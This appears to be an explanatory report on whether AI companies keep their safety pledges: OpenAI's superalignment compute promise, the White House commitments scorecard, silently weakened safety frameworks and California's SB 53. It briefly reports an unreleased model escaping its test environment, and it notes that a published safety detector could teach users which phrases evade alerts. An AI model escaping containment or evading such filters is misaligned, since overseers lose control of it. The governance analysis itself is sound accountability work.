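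The same approach could also help with AI models. A company could log a code identifying the exact model that outside experts had tested, and users' devices could confirm that they were connected to that model, not a later version. This would stop the company from quietly releasing a model the experts had never examined, though it would not improve the tests themselves.

Safety filters are harder to verify this way. If OpenAI published the detector behind its parental alerts, researchers could test it on thousands of conversations without waiting for an alert email. Teenagers could also use it to learn which phrases avoid an alert, much as access to NeuralHash helped researchers find ways around it. OpenAI could limit that risk by giving the detector only to vetted testers, but everyone else would then have to trust their findings. Attestation also doesn't cover the trained people who decide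 whether to send an alert.

This method is least suited to promises about a whole company. Apple only needs to prove what is running on the servers that receive a request, because no other machine can decrypt it. A promise to spend a share of computing power on safety, or not to train a certain kind of model, concerns every machine the company owns or rents. Valid attestations from some of those machines would not show what the others are running.

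## Two sets of AI pledges from July 2023: OpenAI's computing power and the White House commitments

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI made a promise about a share of its computing power. The evidence of whether it kept that promise is in budgets and logs that only the company holds, and outsiders know what it did mostly from people who worked there. On 21 July, OpenAI and six other AI companies made eight broader commitments to the White House, on subjects ranging from testing models to protecting them from theft. To assess these, researchers scored what the companies chose to publish.

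### What OpenAI pledged

AI companies train and run their models on large numbers of specialized chips, and teams inside a company compete for time on them. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised a share of its computing power, or compute, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, and wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later in the post, it said this would happen "over the next four years".

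The team first wanted to build an AI system that could do safety research about as well as a person. That meant using AI to help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone, searching automatically for bad behavior, and deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the tests caught them. OpenAI would use "vast amounts of compute" only after that, to run the automated researcher at scale.

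### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike left. The Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that its computing budget had never come close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings. According to these sources, senior managers routinely refused the team's requests, and the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

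The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company or both. Five said the team's access to chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned, while the sixth said the team had been short of chips from the start. All six said it received far less than 20%. Leike wrote publicly after resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

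In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation that drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents reported how much computing power the team received. According to Tech Brew, a technology news site that summarized the article, the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's total, on the company's oldest hardware. Tech Brew does not specify whether that total is the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 or the larger amount it had later.

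There is good evidence of the shortage. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its pledge, because the pledge could mean several very different amounts of computing power.

### How much 20% could mean

One of Kahn's sources said the team was never told how to calculate its share. It might have been 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or just 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of it in the fourth. Many people also understood the pledge to cover 20% of whatever computing power OpenAI had at any given time, including chips it bought later.

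A hypothetical example shows how much these readings differ. Suppose a company had 100,000 chips in July 2023 and doubled its total every year. A chip-year is the computing that one chip supplies by running for one year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 chips in every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
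| 20% of one year's use of the 2023 chips, spread evenly | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 20% of one year's use of the 2023 chips, mostly delivered late | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |
| 20% of the growing total | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 300,000 |

Under the most generous reading, safety research gets 15 times as much computing power as under the least generous one. In the first year, it gets 20 times as much as under the late schedule.

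Growth also makes a fixed promise shrink in relative terms. If the company's total grows by a factor *g* each year, an even 5% of the 2023 amount is only

5% / *g*^(*t* − 1)

of the company's computing power in year *t*. With *g* = 2, the share falls from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth. On the late schedule, the 17,000 chips in the final year are about 2% of the 800,000 the company would have by then. It could keep its promise in full without ever giving safety researchers more than about 2% of its chips.

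The New Yorker's figure therefore does not prove a breach. A team that received 1% to 2% in its first year got far less than a promise of 20% every year required, and well below the 5% a year of an even schedule, but it was on track if most of the computing was due at the end. Fortune's finding does not prove a breach either, because the team lasted only a little over ten months, and an even schedule would have given it about 4% of one year's computing by then.

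OpenAI never announced a late schedule, and nobody seems to have told the team about one. Such a schedule could have been sensible, since the plan needed most of its computing power only once the automated researcher existed. But it would mean that outsiders could not call the promise broken until July 2027, more than three years after the team ceased to exist.

Two other words in the pledge are just as vague. "Secured" could cover only the chips OpenAI was already using or also those it had ordered. A company with 100,000 chips running and a contract for 200,000 more would have to provide 20,000 chips under the first meaning and 60,000 under the second. "Compute" could mean the number of chips or the amount of work they do. The New Yorker's detail about old hardware matters because, if an old chip does a third of the work of a new one, 3,000 old chips are equivalent to 1,000 new ones.

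### How OpenAI described the pledge later

In a letter of 22 July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). The senators left out the pledge's limit to computing power secured by July 2023 and broadened its subject from superintelligence to AI safety in general. They asked OpenAI to describe the steps it was taking if the answer was yes, and to give the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

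OpenAI answered yes. It told the senators that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and not to one team. In a post on 1 August, which Dataconomy (2024) reproduced, Altman likewise wrote that "safety efforts across the entire company" would get at least a fifth of OpenAI's computing resources. The letter still referred to computing resources that OpenAI "had secured", but Altman's post did not, so on its face he was promising a share of the growing total, the most expensive reading in the table.

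OpenAI's 2023 post supports its point about the team. In the post, the company called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but also wrote that "we expect many teams to contribute". Readers could easily have missed the second statement because the opening paragraph announced the team and the 20% in a single sentence.

In the 2023 post, OpenAI reserved the 20% for superintelligence alignment and described the new team's work as coming "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. The post therefore does not support the broader claim about safety in general. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips uses 2,000 to study the control of superintelligent AI, 6,000 to test new models before release and 12,000 to train its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. It uses 20% of its chips for "safety efforts across the entire company", but only 2% for the work that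 the 2023 post described.

The 20% figure came up again in August 2026. After an unreleased model escaped its test environment, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources toward safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) covered the company's estimate of how much computing power its new monitoring would need. A 20% overhead is smaller than a 20% share of all computing power. If monitoring added 20% to every job OpenAI ran, it would use 20/120, or about 17%, of the total. OpenAI could count nearly all of that toward the pledge as Altman worded it in 2024. Under the 2023 wording, it would have to explain how monitoring today's models helps solve the problem of aligning superintelligent ones.

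### The records an auditor would have needed

An auditor could have settled most of this with five sets of records:

- an inventory of the chips OpenAI owned, rented or had under contract on 5 July 2023, with delivery dates
- the internal decision that fixed the unit and the yearly schedule, if anyone made one
- the quarterly computing budgets, with every request for extra capacity and the answer to it
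- usage logs showing the team, the type of chip and the hours for each job
- a written rule for which projects count, with descriptions of those projects

Kahn's account suggests that the budgets and requests exist. The logs probably do too, since a company can hardly ration its chips without knowing who uses them. The internal decision may not exist, which would mean that OpenAI announced a number without working out how much computing power it had promised.

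Classifying the projects would take the most judgment, because a method that stops a chatbot from lying may also make it a better product. An auditor could ask two specialists to judge independently which jobs in a random sample count toward the pledge, then publish the shares that both, only one and neither accepted. OpenAI would have a fair reason to keep the size of its chip supply secret, but publishing percentages wouldn't reveal it.

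On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organizations that study or test AI models, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company. Their stated task is to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. They could also check the computing power pledge before it expires if OpenAI gave them the allocation records.

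### Eight commitments to the White House

The White House commitments covered far more topics than OpenAI's pledge but contained no numbers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024.

The 30 yes-or-no indicators that Wang and colleagues used to score the 16 companies take their wording directly from the commitments.

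| Commitment | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Have insiders and outsiders attack models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming) | 3 |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 |
| Protect model weights from theft | 3 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 4 |
| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 7 |
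| Research risks to society | 4 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards, so the commitment to protect them matters more than its share of the total score. It has three indicators, and every indicator counts equally. A company that did nothing to protect its weights would lose only 10 percentage points, compared with 23 for a company that published nothing about its models.

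The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They gathered blog posts, technical reports and policies by hand, and used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, citing a source and a quotation for each score. A company got a point only if its documents gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described.

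The average score was 52%, according to the published abstract by Wang and colleagues. Other versions of the paper give 53% or 54%, but the 16 scores it lists work out to 52.5%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of 30 points, and Apple last with 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The results section has 22.9% for this commitment. That can't be right, because five companies shared all the points and the three best had two each, which leaves room for at most eight points out of 48, or 17%.)

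### What a zero means

Each zero may mean either that the company broke its promise or that it kept the promise but did not publish enough proof. Apart from the one on public reporting, the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence that they were keeping them.

If a share *c* of the promised measures exists, and companies publish adequate evidence for a share *d* of those, the score is *cd*. With a score of 17% for model weights, *c* could be anywhere from 17%, if the companies published adequate evidence for every measure they took, to 100%, if they took every promised measure but published adequate evidence for only 17% of them. Searching more documents would correct zeros the researchers gave by mistake, but it could not separate *c* from *d*. Google's clinic visits posed the same difficulty, because testers could see only the combined effect of detection and deletion.

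Companies have good reason to keep the details of their security secret, since a description of how a company watches for disloyal employees could help a disloyal employee. But some companies still published general information. Anthropic disclosed that it had a program against insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and controls on access. Since at least one company earned each of the three points, the others could probably have disclosed something similar without helping a thief.

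The scope of the commitments explains some of the zeros. The White House asked all the signatories to make essentially the same promises, although some largely do not develop models and so have few weights to protect. The commitments also applied only to new models above a certain level. For companies that signed in July 2023, these were models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. For those that signed in September, they were models more powerful than the company's own best. A July signatory that never built a model more powerful than GPT-4 could therefore argue that the commitments covered none of its models.

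The companies promised to report publicly, so failing to disclose this information breaks the commitment. OpenAI scored zero for reporting its models' limitations and zero for reporting their suitable uses. Unless the researchers overlooked a document or set a higher standard than the White House had, OpenAI failed to keep those parts of its commitment. These two zeros are better evidence of a broken promise than the zeros that all 11 companies received for model weights.

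### What a point means

Points are also weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers credited what companies wrote without testing it. They excluded news reports and leaks so that every company would control its own score. This was fair to the companies, but it ruled out Fortune's account of the superalignment team. OpenAI received the point for advancing AI safety research and the highest score overall, seven months after half a dozen insiders had described how it deprived its best-known safety team of chips. It did not receive the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, a point that required published evidence that such a team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks.

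Some points required very little. All 16 companies earned the point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them.

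The commitment on marking AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92%, partly because half the companies made no models that produce either and received full marks by default. Leaving out the 32 points they received this way would lower the overall average from 52.5% to about 49%, a small change.

The wording of the commitments was a bigger problem for the scoring. The two scorers gave the same answer in 76% of cases, and the researchers settled the other 117 of the 480 scores in a later discussion. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Another team could reasonably arrive at different scores for individual companies, especially on questions as broad as whether a company "advances privacy". The gap between OpenAI's 83% and Anthropic's 80% comes from a single point in the scoring, so it is weak evidence of a difference between the two companies.

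Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* illustrates how much the judgment of whether a company kept its commitments depends on the standard used. In July 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked AI companies' safety work, told the publication that most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. OpenAI's reward program for people who report flaws excluded problems with its models. Five months later, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for its reward programs. OpenAI may have widened the program in between, or the researchers may have accepted a narrower one.

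Stein-Perlman also found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk the White House commitments specifically mentioned. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, a possible precursor to self-copying. Wang and colleagues' assessment agrees on this question, since it gave only OpenAI and Anthropic a point for red-teaming that covered every risk the commitments listed.

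### Asking the companies directly

In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to companies that had signed the White House commitments or a separate agreement on AI in elections. It asked what they had done about each numbered commitment. It said it would judge them on their replies and on material they had already provided, in a review it planned to publish in February 2025.

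Asking companies directly removes one cause of a false zero, because a company can point to a document that researchers would not have found. It also lets companies disclose something for the first time. But the replies the Brennan Center published show that companies may reveal little when asked. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, did not address the commitments one by one. The reply discussed the encryption of customers' data at length but did not explain how Amazon protects its own model weights from theft or guards against insiders.

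Google addressed each commitment separately. On model weights, it wrote that it develops and stores its models on its own infrastructure, "where we can apply our Secure AI Framework", and that central security teams support this work. This is more specific than Amazon's reply, but "can apply" doesn't mean that Google applies the framework to every model, and the answer doesn't mention a program against insider threats.

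A company may have excellent security but describe it only in general terms, or it may describe its plans in detail but too favorably. To tell whether a company has broken a commitment or just hasn't disclosed how it kept it, someone outside the company has to see evidence that the public doesn't. For model weights, an auditor could compare the list of employees with access against the access logs and hire specialists to try to steal the weights. The public would need to learn only whether the attempt succeeded and whether the company fixed the weakness.

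### The commitments since 2024

The companies said they intended to follow the White House commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues point out that this did not undo the companies' commitments. It also did not remove any supervision, because the White House had never set up a way to monitor the commitments.

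Companies have therefore mostly judged themselves. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing documents about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted those documents only as public reporting. Salesforce cited its reward program for reporting flaws but did not specify that the program covered AI systems. Anthropic did better by publishing a page that lists each of its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken. Anthropic wrote the descriptions itself, but outsiders can at least check the page for gaps.

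Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish such an account within about six months of making a commitment and that governments specify in advance what evidence would be enough. The scores are almost two years old and apply to models that the companies have since replaced, though newer scorecards such as the 2026 AI Safety Index also grade AI companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, nine of the 16 White House signatories and seven other companies also promised to publish how they would assess their models' risks and at what level of risk they would act.

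## AI safety frameworks that change after publication

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, most of them after the Seoul summit. Each company writes its own framework and can change it at any time, even just before a promise is due. Anyone checking whether a company kept a promise must first work out which version applies.

### What a framework contains

According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a complete framework identifies the risks, sets how much risk the company will accept, describes the safeguards and specifies who decides. The framework's central rules are promises to have certain safeguards in place once a model reaches a given level of capability, and to pause if they aren't ready.

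*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) quotes a rule from version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026. The rule involved the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of stronger protections against theft. If a model in training proved as capable as one that needed those protections, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

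A safety rule that takes effect when a model reaches a threshold places little burden on the company before then. Complying may then take months of work and lose the company its lead over competitors, so the company is most tempted to rewrite the rule shortly before it applies. Someone who reads only the rewritten version will not see that the commitment changed.

Many promises are also too vague to enforce. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard was demanding, but a company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, which left them free to decide later whether to take them.

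The scores measure companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, and at least six of the companies have since replaced the text that was scored. Stelling and colleagues warned that without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has adapted its framework for good reasons or weakened it.

### How Zhu counted silent changes

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the 12 frameworks and anything each company had published about its revisions. The September 2026 study traces 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies. A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, with wording as strong as "must" or as weak as "may".

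A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold, the responsible party, the strength of the obligation, what the company will disclose, or the consequence of a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength is not. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

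| Result | What changed | What the company's account said |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta had promised not to release models above its "high" risk threshold. It now allows release if safeguards reduce the risk enough. | The changelog gives both the old rule and the new one. |
| Partially announced | Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It now promises to do so at least every twelve. | The changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not the direction. |
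| Silent | OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". Only an optional clause on outside testing remains. | None of the changelog's 12 items mentions it. |

If a revision contains *M* material changes, of which *P* are partially announced and *S* are silent, there are two versions of the silent revision rate:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

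The companies published an account of eight of the 12 revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Of these changes, 118 were unannounced and 134 were partially announced. The rate of unannounced changes is therefore 64% (252/392) on the strict count, which includes partially announced changes, and 30% (118/392) on the lenient count, which excludes them.

| Revision | Words in the company's account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
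|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 4,710 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 14,274 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 1,971 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 863 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 358 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 1,353 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 291 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 2,139 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

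Longer explanations were not always more complete. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its framework and left two-thirds of the changes at least partly unexplained, while Google DeepMind's 358-word explanation was more complete. Explanations that listed more separate items tended to miss fewer changes, but eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

The totals exclude xAI, which made 88 material changes in four revisions and published no account of any. Counting all 88 as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. The totals also exclude five Anthropic revisions that came with a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Zhu checked one of these, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the redline showed all five material changes. Judged by Anthropic's written summaries alone, two of the five would count as silent on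 the strict reading.

Companies also replaced nine files without changing their version numbers. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a corrected name or link. But in early 2025 Meta changed the scope of its framework to exclude models that only match the most advanced ones, and still labeled the document version 1.1.

### Weakened promises and new ones

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. (The counts for the separate revisions add up to 307, which gives the same percentage.) "Relocated" means the commitment remained only in another document or as a recommendation. When a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%.

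The frameworks did not necessarily become weaker overall, because the companies also added 173 commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. With additions included, about 48% of all material changes were weakenings. These figures also don't reflect importance, since a promise to pause training counts as much as a promise to hold a meeting.

Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, which counts a change as silent unless the company made clear what had happened to the commitment, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, which counts a change as silent only if the company didn't mention even its general area, the figures were 33% and 30%.

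The pattern held in seven of the eight revisions. If each revision had a 50% chance of fitting the pattern, seven or more would fit it 3.5% of the time. Some comparisons rest on very few cases. OpenAI's revision, for example, strengthened only two commitments.

### How reliable the coding is

No human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who wrote the rules and knew the hypothesis. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the first round of coding, and Claude models did the second round as a check. Anthropic's two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes.

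Two of these models separately coded a sample of 50 commitments. Their coding closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material, but less closely on whether a company had announced them. Agreement on the second question was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The strict rate in the sample was 52% and 55% by the models' coding, compared with 58% by Zhu's. The true rate may therefore be a few points below 64%, though it is probably still more than half.

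The lenient rate is much less certain. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and moved many from "silent" to "partially announced". When Zhu counted changed sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

These figures don't show whether the omissions were deliberate. Summarizing a revision by theme can leave out details unintentionally. That alone wouldn't explain why weakenings were less visible, but the writers may have been more enthusiastic about what they had added. No comparable figure exists for other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

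### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Of its 86 material changes, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one and 26 were additions. Anthropic's account of the changes clearly identified 28 of them, including 14 of the 26 additions but only 13 of the 56 that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The other 58 count as omitted from the account on a strict reading, and 27 of those do even on a lenient one.

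| Commitment in version 2.2 | What became of it in version 3.0 | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training if a model needs stronger security than Anthropic has | Anthropic will delay development only in certain situations that depend on its competitors | Announced |
| Run a full assessment after a large jump in capability or six months of improvements | Publish a report on risks every three to six months | Partially announced, because it gave the new schedule but did not mention dropping the capability trigger |
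| Keep a list of other capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | Removed | Silent |
| Plan audits of the security program, including independent tests by experts | A more general version appears in a separate compliance document | Silent |

Anthropic explained the most important change publicly and at length, so a reader of its account would have learned about the pause but missed many smaller changes. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, who write for the AI governance research group GovAI, point out that Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without giving a reason in the document.

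Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to recording differences between versions in a changelog. The entry for version 3.0 calls it "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to a summary elsewhere. Anthropic has published a redline with every later version but not with this one. A redline would have marked nearly every line, so a list of changed commitments would have been more useful.

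### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic argued that the danger from AI depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others continued, it said, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. "It wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models," chief science officer Jared Kaplan told TIME, as Futurism reported.

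Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a second reason in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The old policy seemed to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers once models passed certain thresholds. Anthropic's leaders thought models might pass those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to put that protection in place in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had passed one could therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, but he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments.

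A pause might not have alarmed anyone else, either. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If a company stopped work on such uncertain evidence, others might think it was raising a false alarm.

Anthropic's old commitment to pause was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund note that a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Karnofsky acknowledges that many people nevertheless thought Anthropic had committed to pause whatever others did, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

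Critics reply that the promise was useful even if Anthropic might never have paused. Williams and Freund argue that breaking it by deploying a model would have drawn public scrutiny, and that a pause would have been a credible warning. They expect less attention for a report that admits high risk but defends the release. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reporting. On balance, they still prefer an honest account of what Anthropic will do to a promise it wouldn't keep.

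Karnofsky's point about pressure is persuasive, but it supports more than one remedy. Anthropic could have kept its commitment to pause and let an outside body decide when a model had crossed the threshold. That would not address the argument that pausing unilaterally is harmful, which depends on a prediction about competitors that nobody has been able to test.

### What replaced the old commitments

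Anthropic still promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. It also promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it can't match. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions apply.

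The main additions are easier to inspect. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that cover its public models and some models it uses only internally, and it must explain why it considers the risks justified. Outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, and Anthropic decides whether a report meets both conditions.

Even so, outside review has led to public disagreement. METR (2026), which had access to non-public material, examined a section of the February report in which Anthropic rated the risk from models automating research as very low, and did not think the report adequately supported that rating. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was skeptical of the reports at first, but wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August edition revealed a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026)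 for August also has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the outside testers in its reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the goal's original wording and its target date of 1 January 2027, and reports that Anthropic reached it on 6 October 2026. Outsiders can check that the wording and date stayed the same, but Anthropic itself made the comparison with the outside testers.

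### A threshold reached after the rewrite

Less than nine months after Anthropic dropped the pause, it announced that it had reached one of its highest thresholds. Version 3.0 defined this threshold as the point at which a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. The old policy used the same measure for its top research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

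According to Karnofsky, declaring that a model had crossed the old threshold would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown. The current policy instead calls for extensive logging of AI development, ambitious security research, alignment tests and further reports. It's uncertain whether the old rule would have applied yet. By July, Anthropic had revised the threshold again to cover its overall pace of progress, including progress it only expects. A day before the filing, it said its newest released model did not appear to meet the threshold. Still, the old rule might soon have required a pause, which had once seemed a remote possibility.

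The numerical threshold at least gave outsiders something to check. Anthropic said in its public August report that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved leaned toward thinking it had not.

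### Google DeepMind's missing "2x"

Google DeepMind removed the number from a similar threshold in September 2025, in an update that it said "sharpened" its definitions. The earlier version covered models that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The new version covers a model that "has been used" in this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

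Google DeepMind removed both the 2x figure and the years that set the baseline. It could fairly argue that the "e.g." made the figure only an example. A model that could speed up research now meets the definition only after someone has used it to do so. Under the old text, an outsider could have cited a doubling in the rate of progress as strong evidence that a model had crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind could now reply that a doubling isn't "substantial" or that the historical rate was higher. Zhu classed the change as a partially announced weakening.

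### Pledges to pause at four companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as models approached dangerous limits. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change in version 3.0.

The texts Zhu compared support the finding in several respects. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. Google DeepMind can now consider how risky its models are relative to competitors' models when it makes decisions, and Meta replaced "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations". OpenAI and Meta weakened their commitments openly, disclosing the changes in their changelogs.

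For the index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest grades, a C+ overall and a B- for its framework, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed overall. The grades are harder to check than the finding about pauses, because the reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Some indicators also reflect the institute's priorities, such as whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. A high grade doesn't mean that a company kept its earlier promises, as Anthropic's top ranking shows.

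### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, so that readers can check the list against the text. California's law already requires companies to justify material changes, and EU rules call for a changelog, but a company can explain why it revised a framework without identifying every promise it changed.

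For Google DeepMind's threshold, an entry could be as short as this: "AI research threshold: removed the 2x example and the 2020–2024 baseline; now requires actual use. Weakened." The company would still have to judge which changes are material and might describe a weakening as a clarification. Publishing a redline with the list would let readers look for omissions, but the list would still be needed because a redline marks edits without explaining their effect. In the redline that Zhu checked, two of the five material changes were not identified as strengthening or weakening the framework.

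Readers also need the old versions to check whether a changelog is complete. Anthropic's separate compliance document has a changelog that covers four versions, but the company had withdrawn the first three from its portal when Zhu looked for them. An auditor with only the current text can still test whether Anthropic does what it promises today.

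## California's law and the disputes over OpenAI's releases

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has legally required the largest AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Companies can still rewrite those frameworks. In the law's first nine months, critics argued three times that OpenAI had not followed its published rules. By early December, no court or regulator appeared to have ruled on any of these disputes.

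### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its framework rules and penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The legal text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires each of these companies to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophe under the law is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

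The framework must address ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, and risks from models the company uses internally. The company decides where to set the thresholds and what to do when a model crosses one.

| What the company must produce | Deadline | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Reviewed at least once a year | The public |
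| A changed framework, with a justification | Within 30 days of a material change | The public |
| A report on each new model, summarizing the risk assessments and their results | By the day of release | The public |
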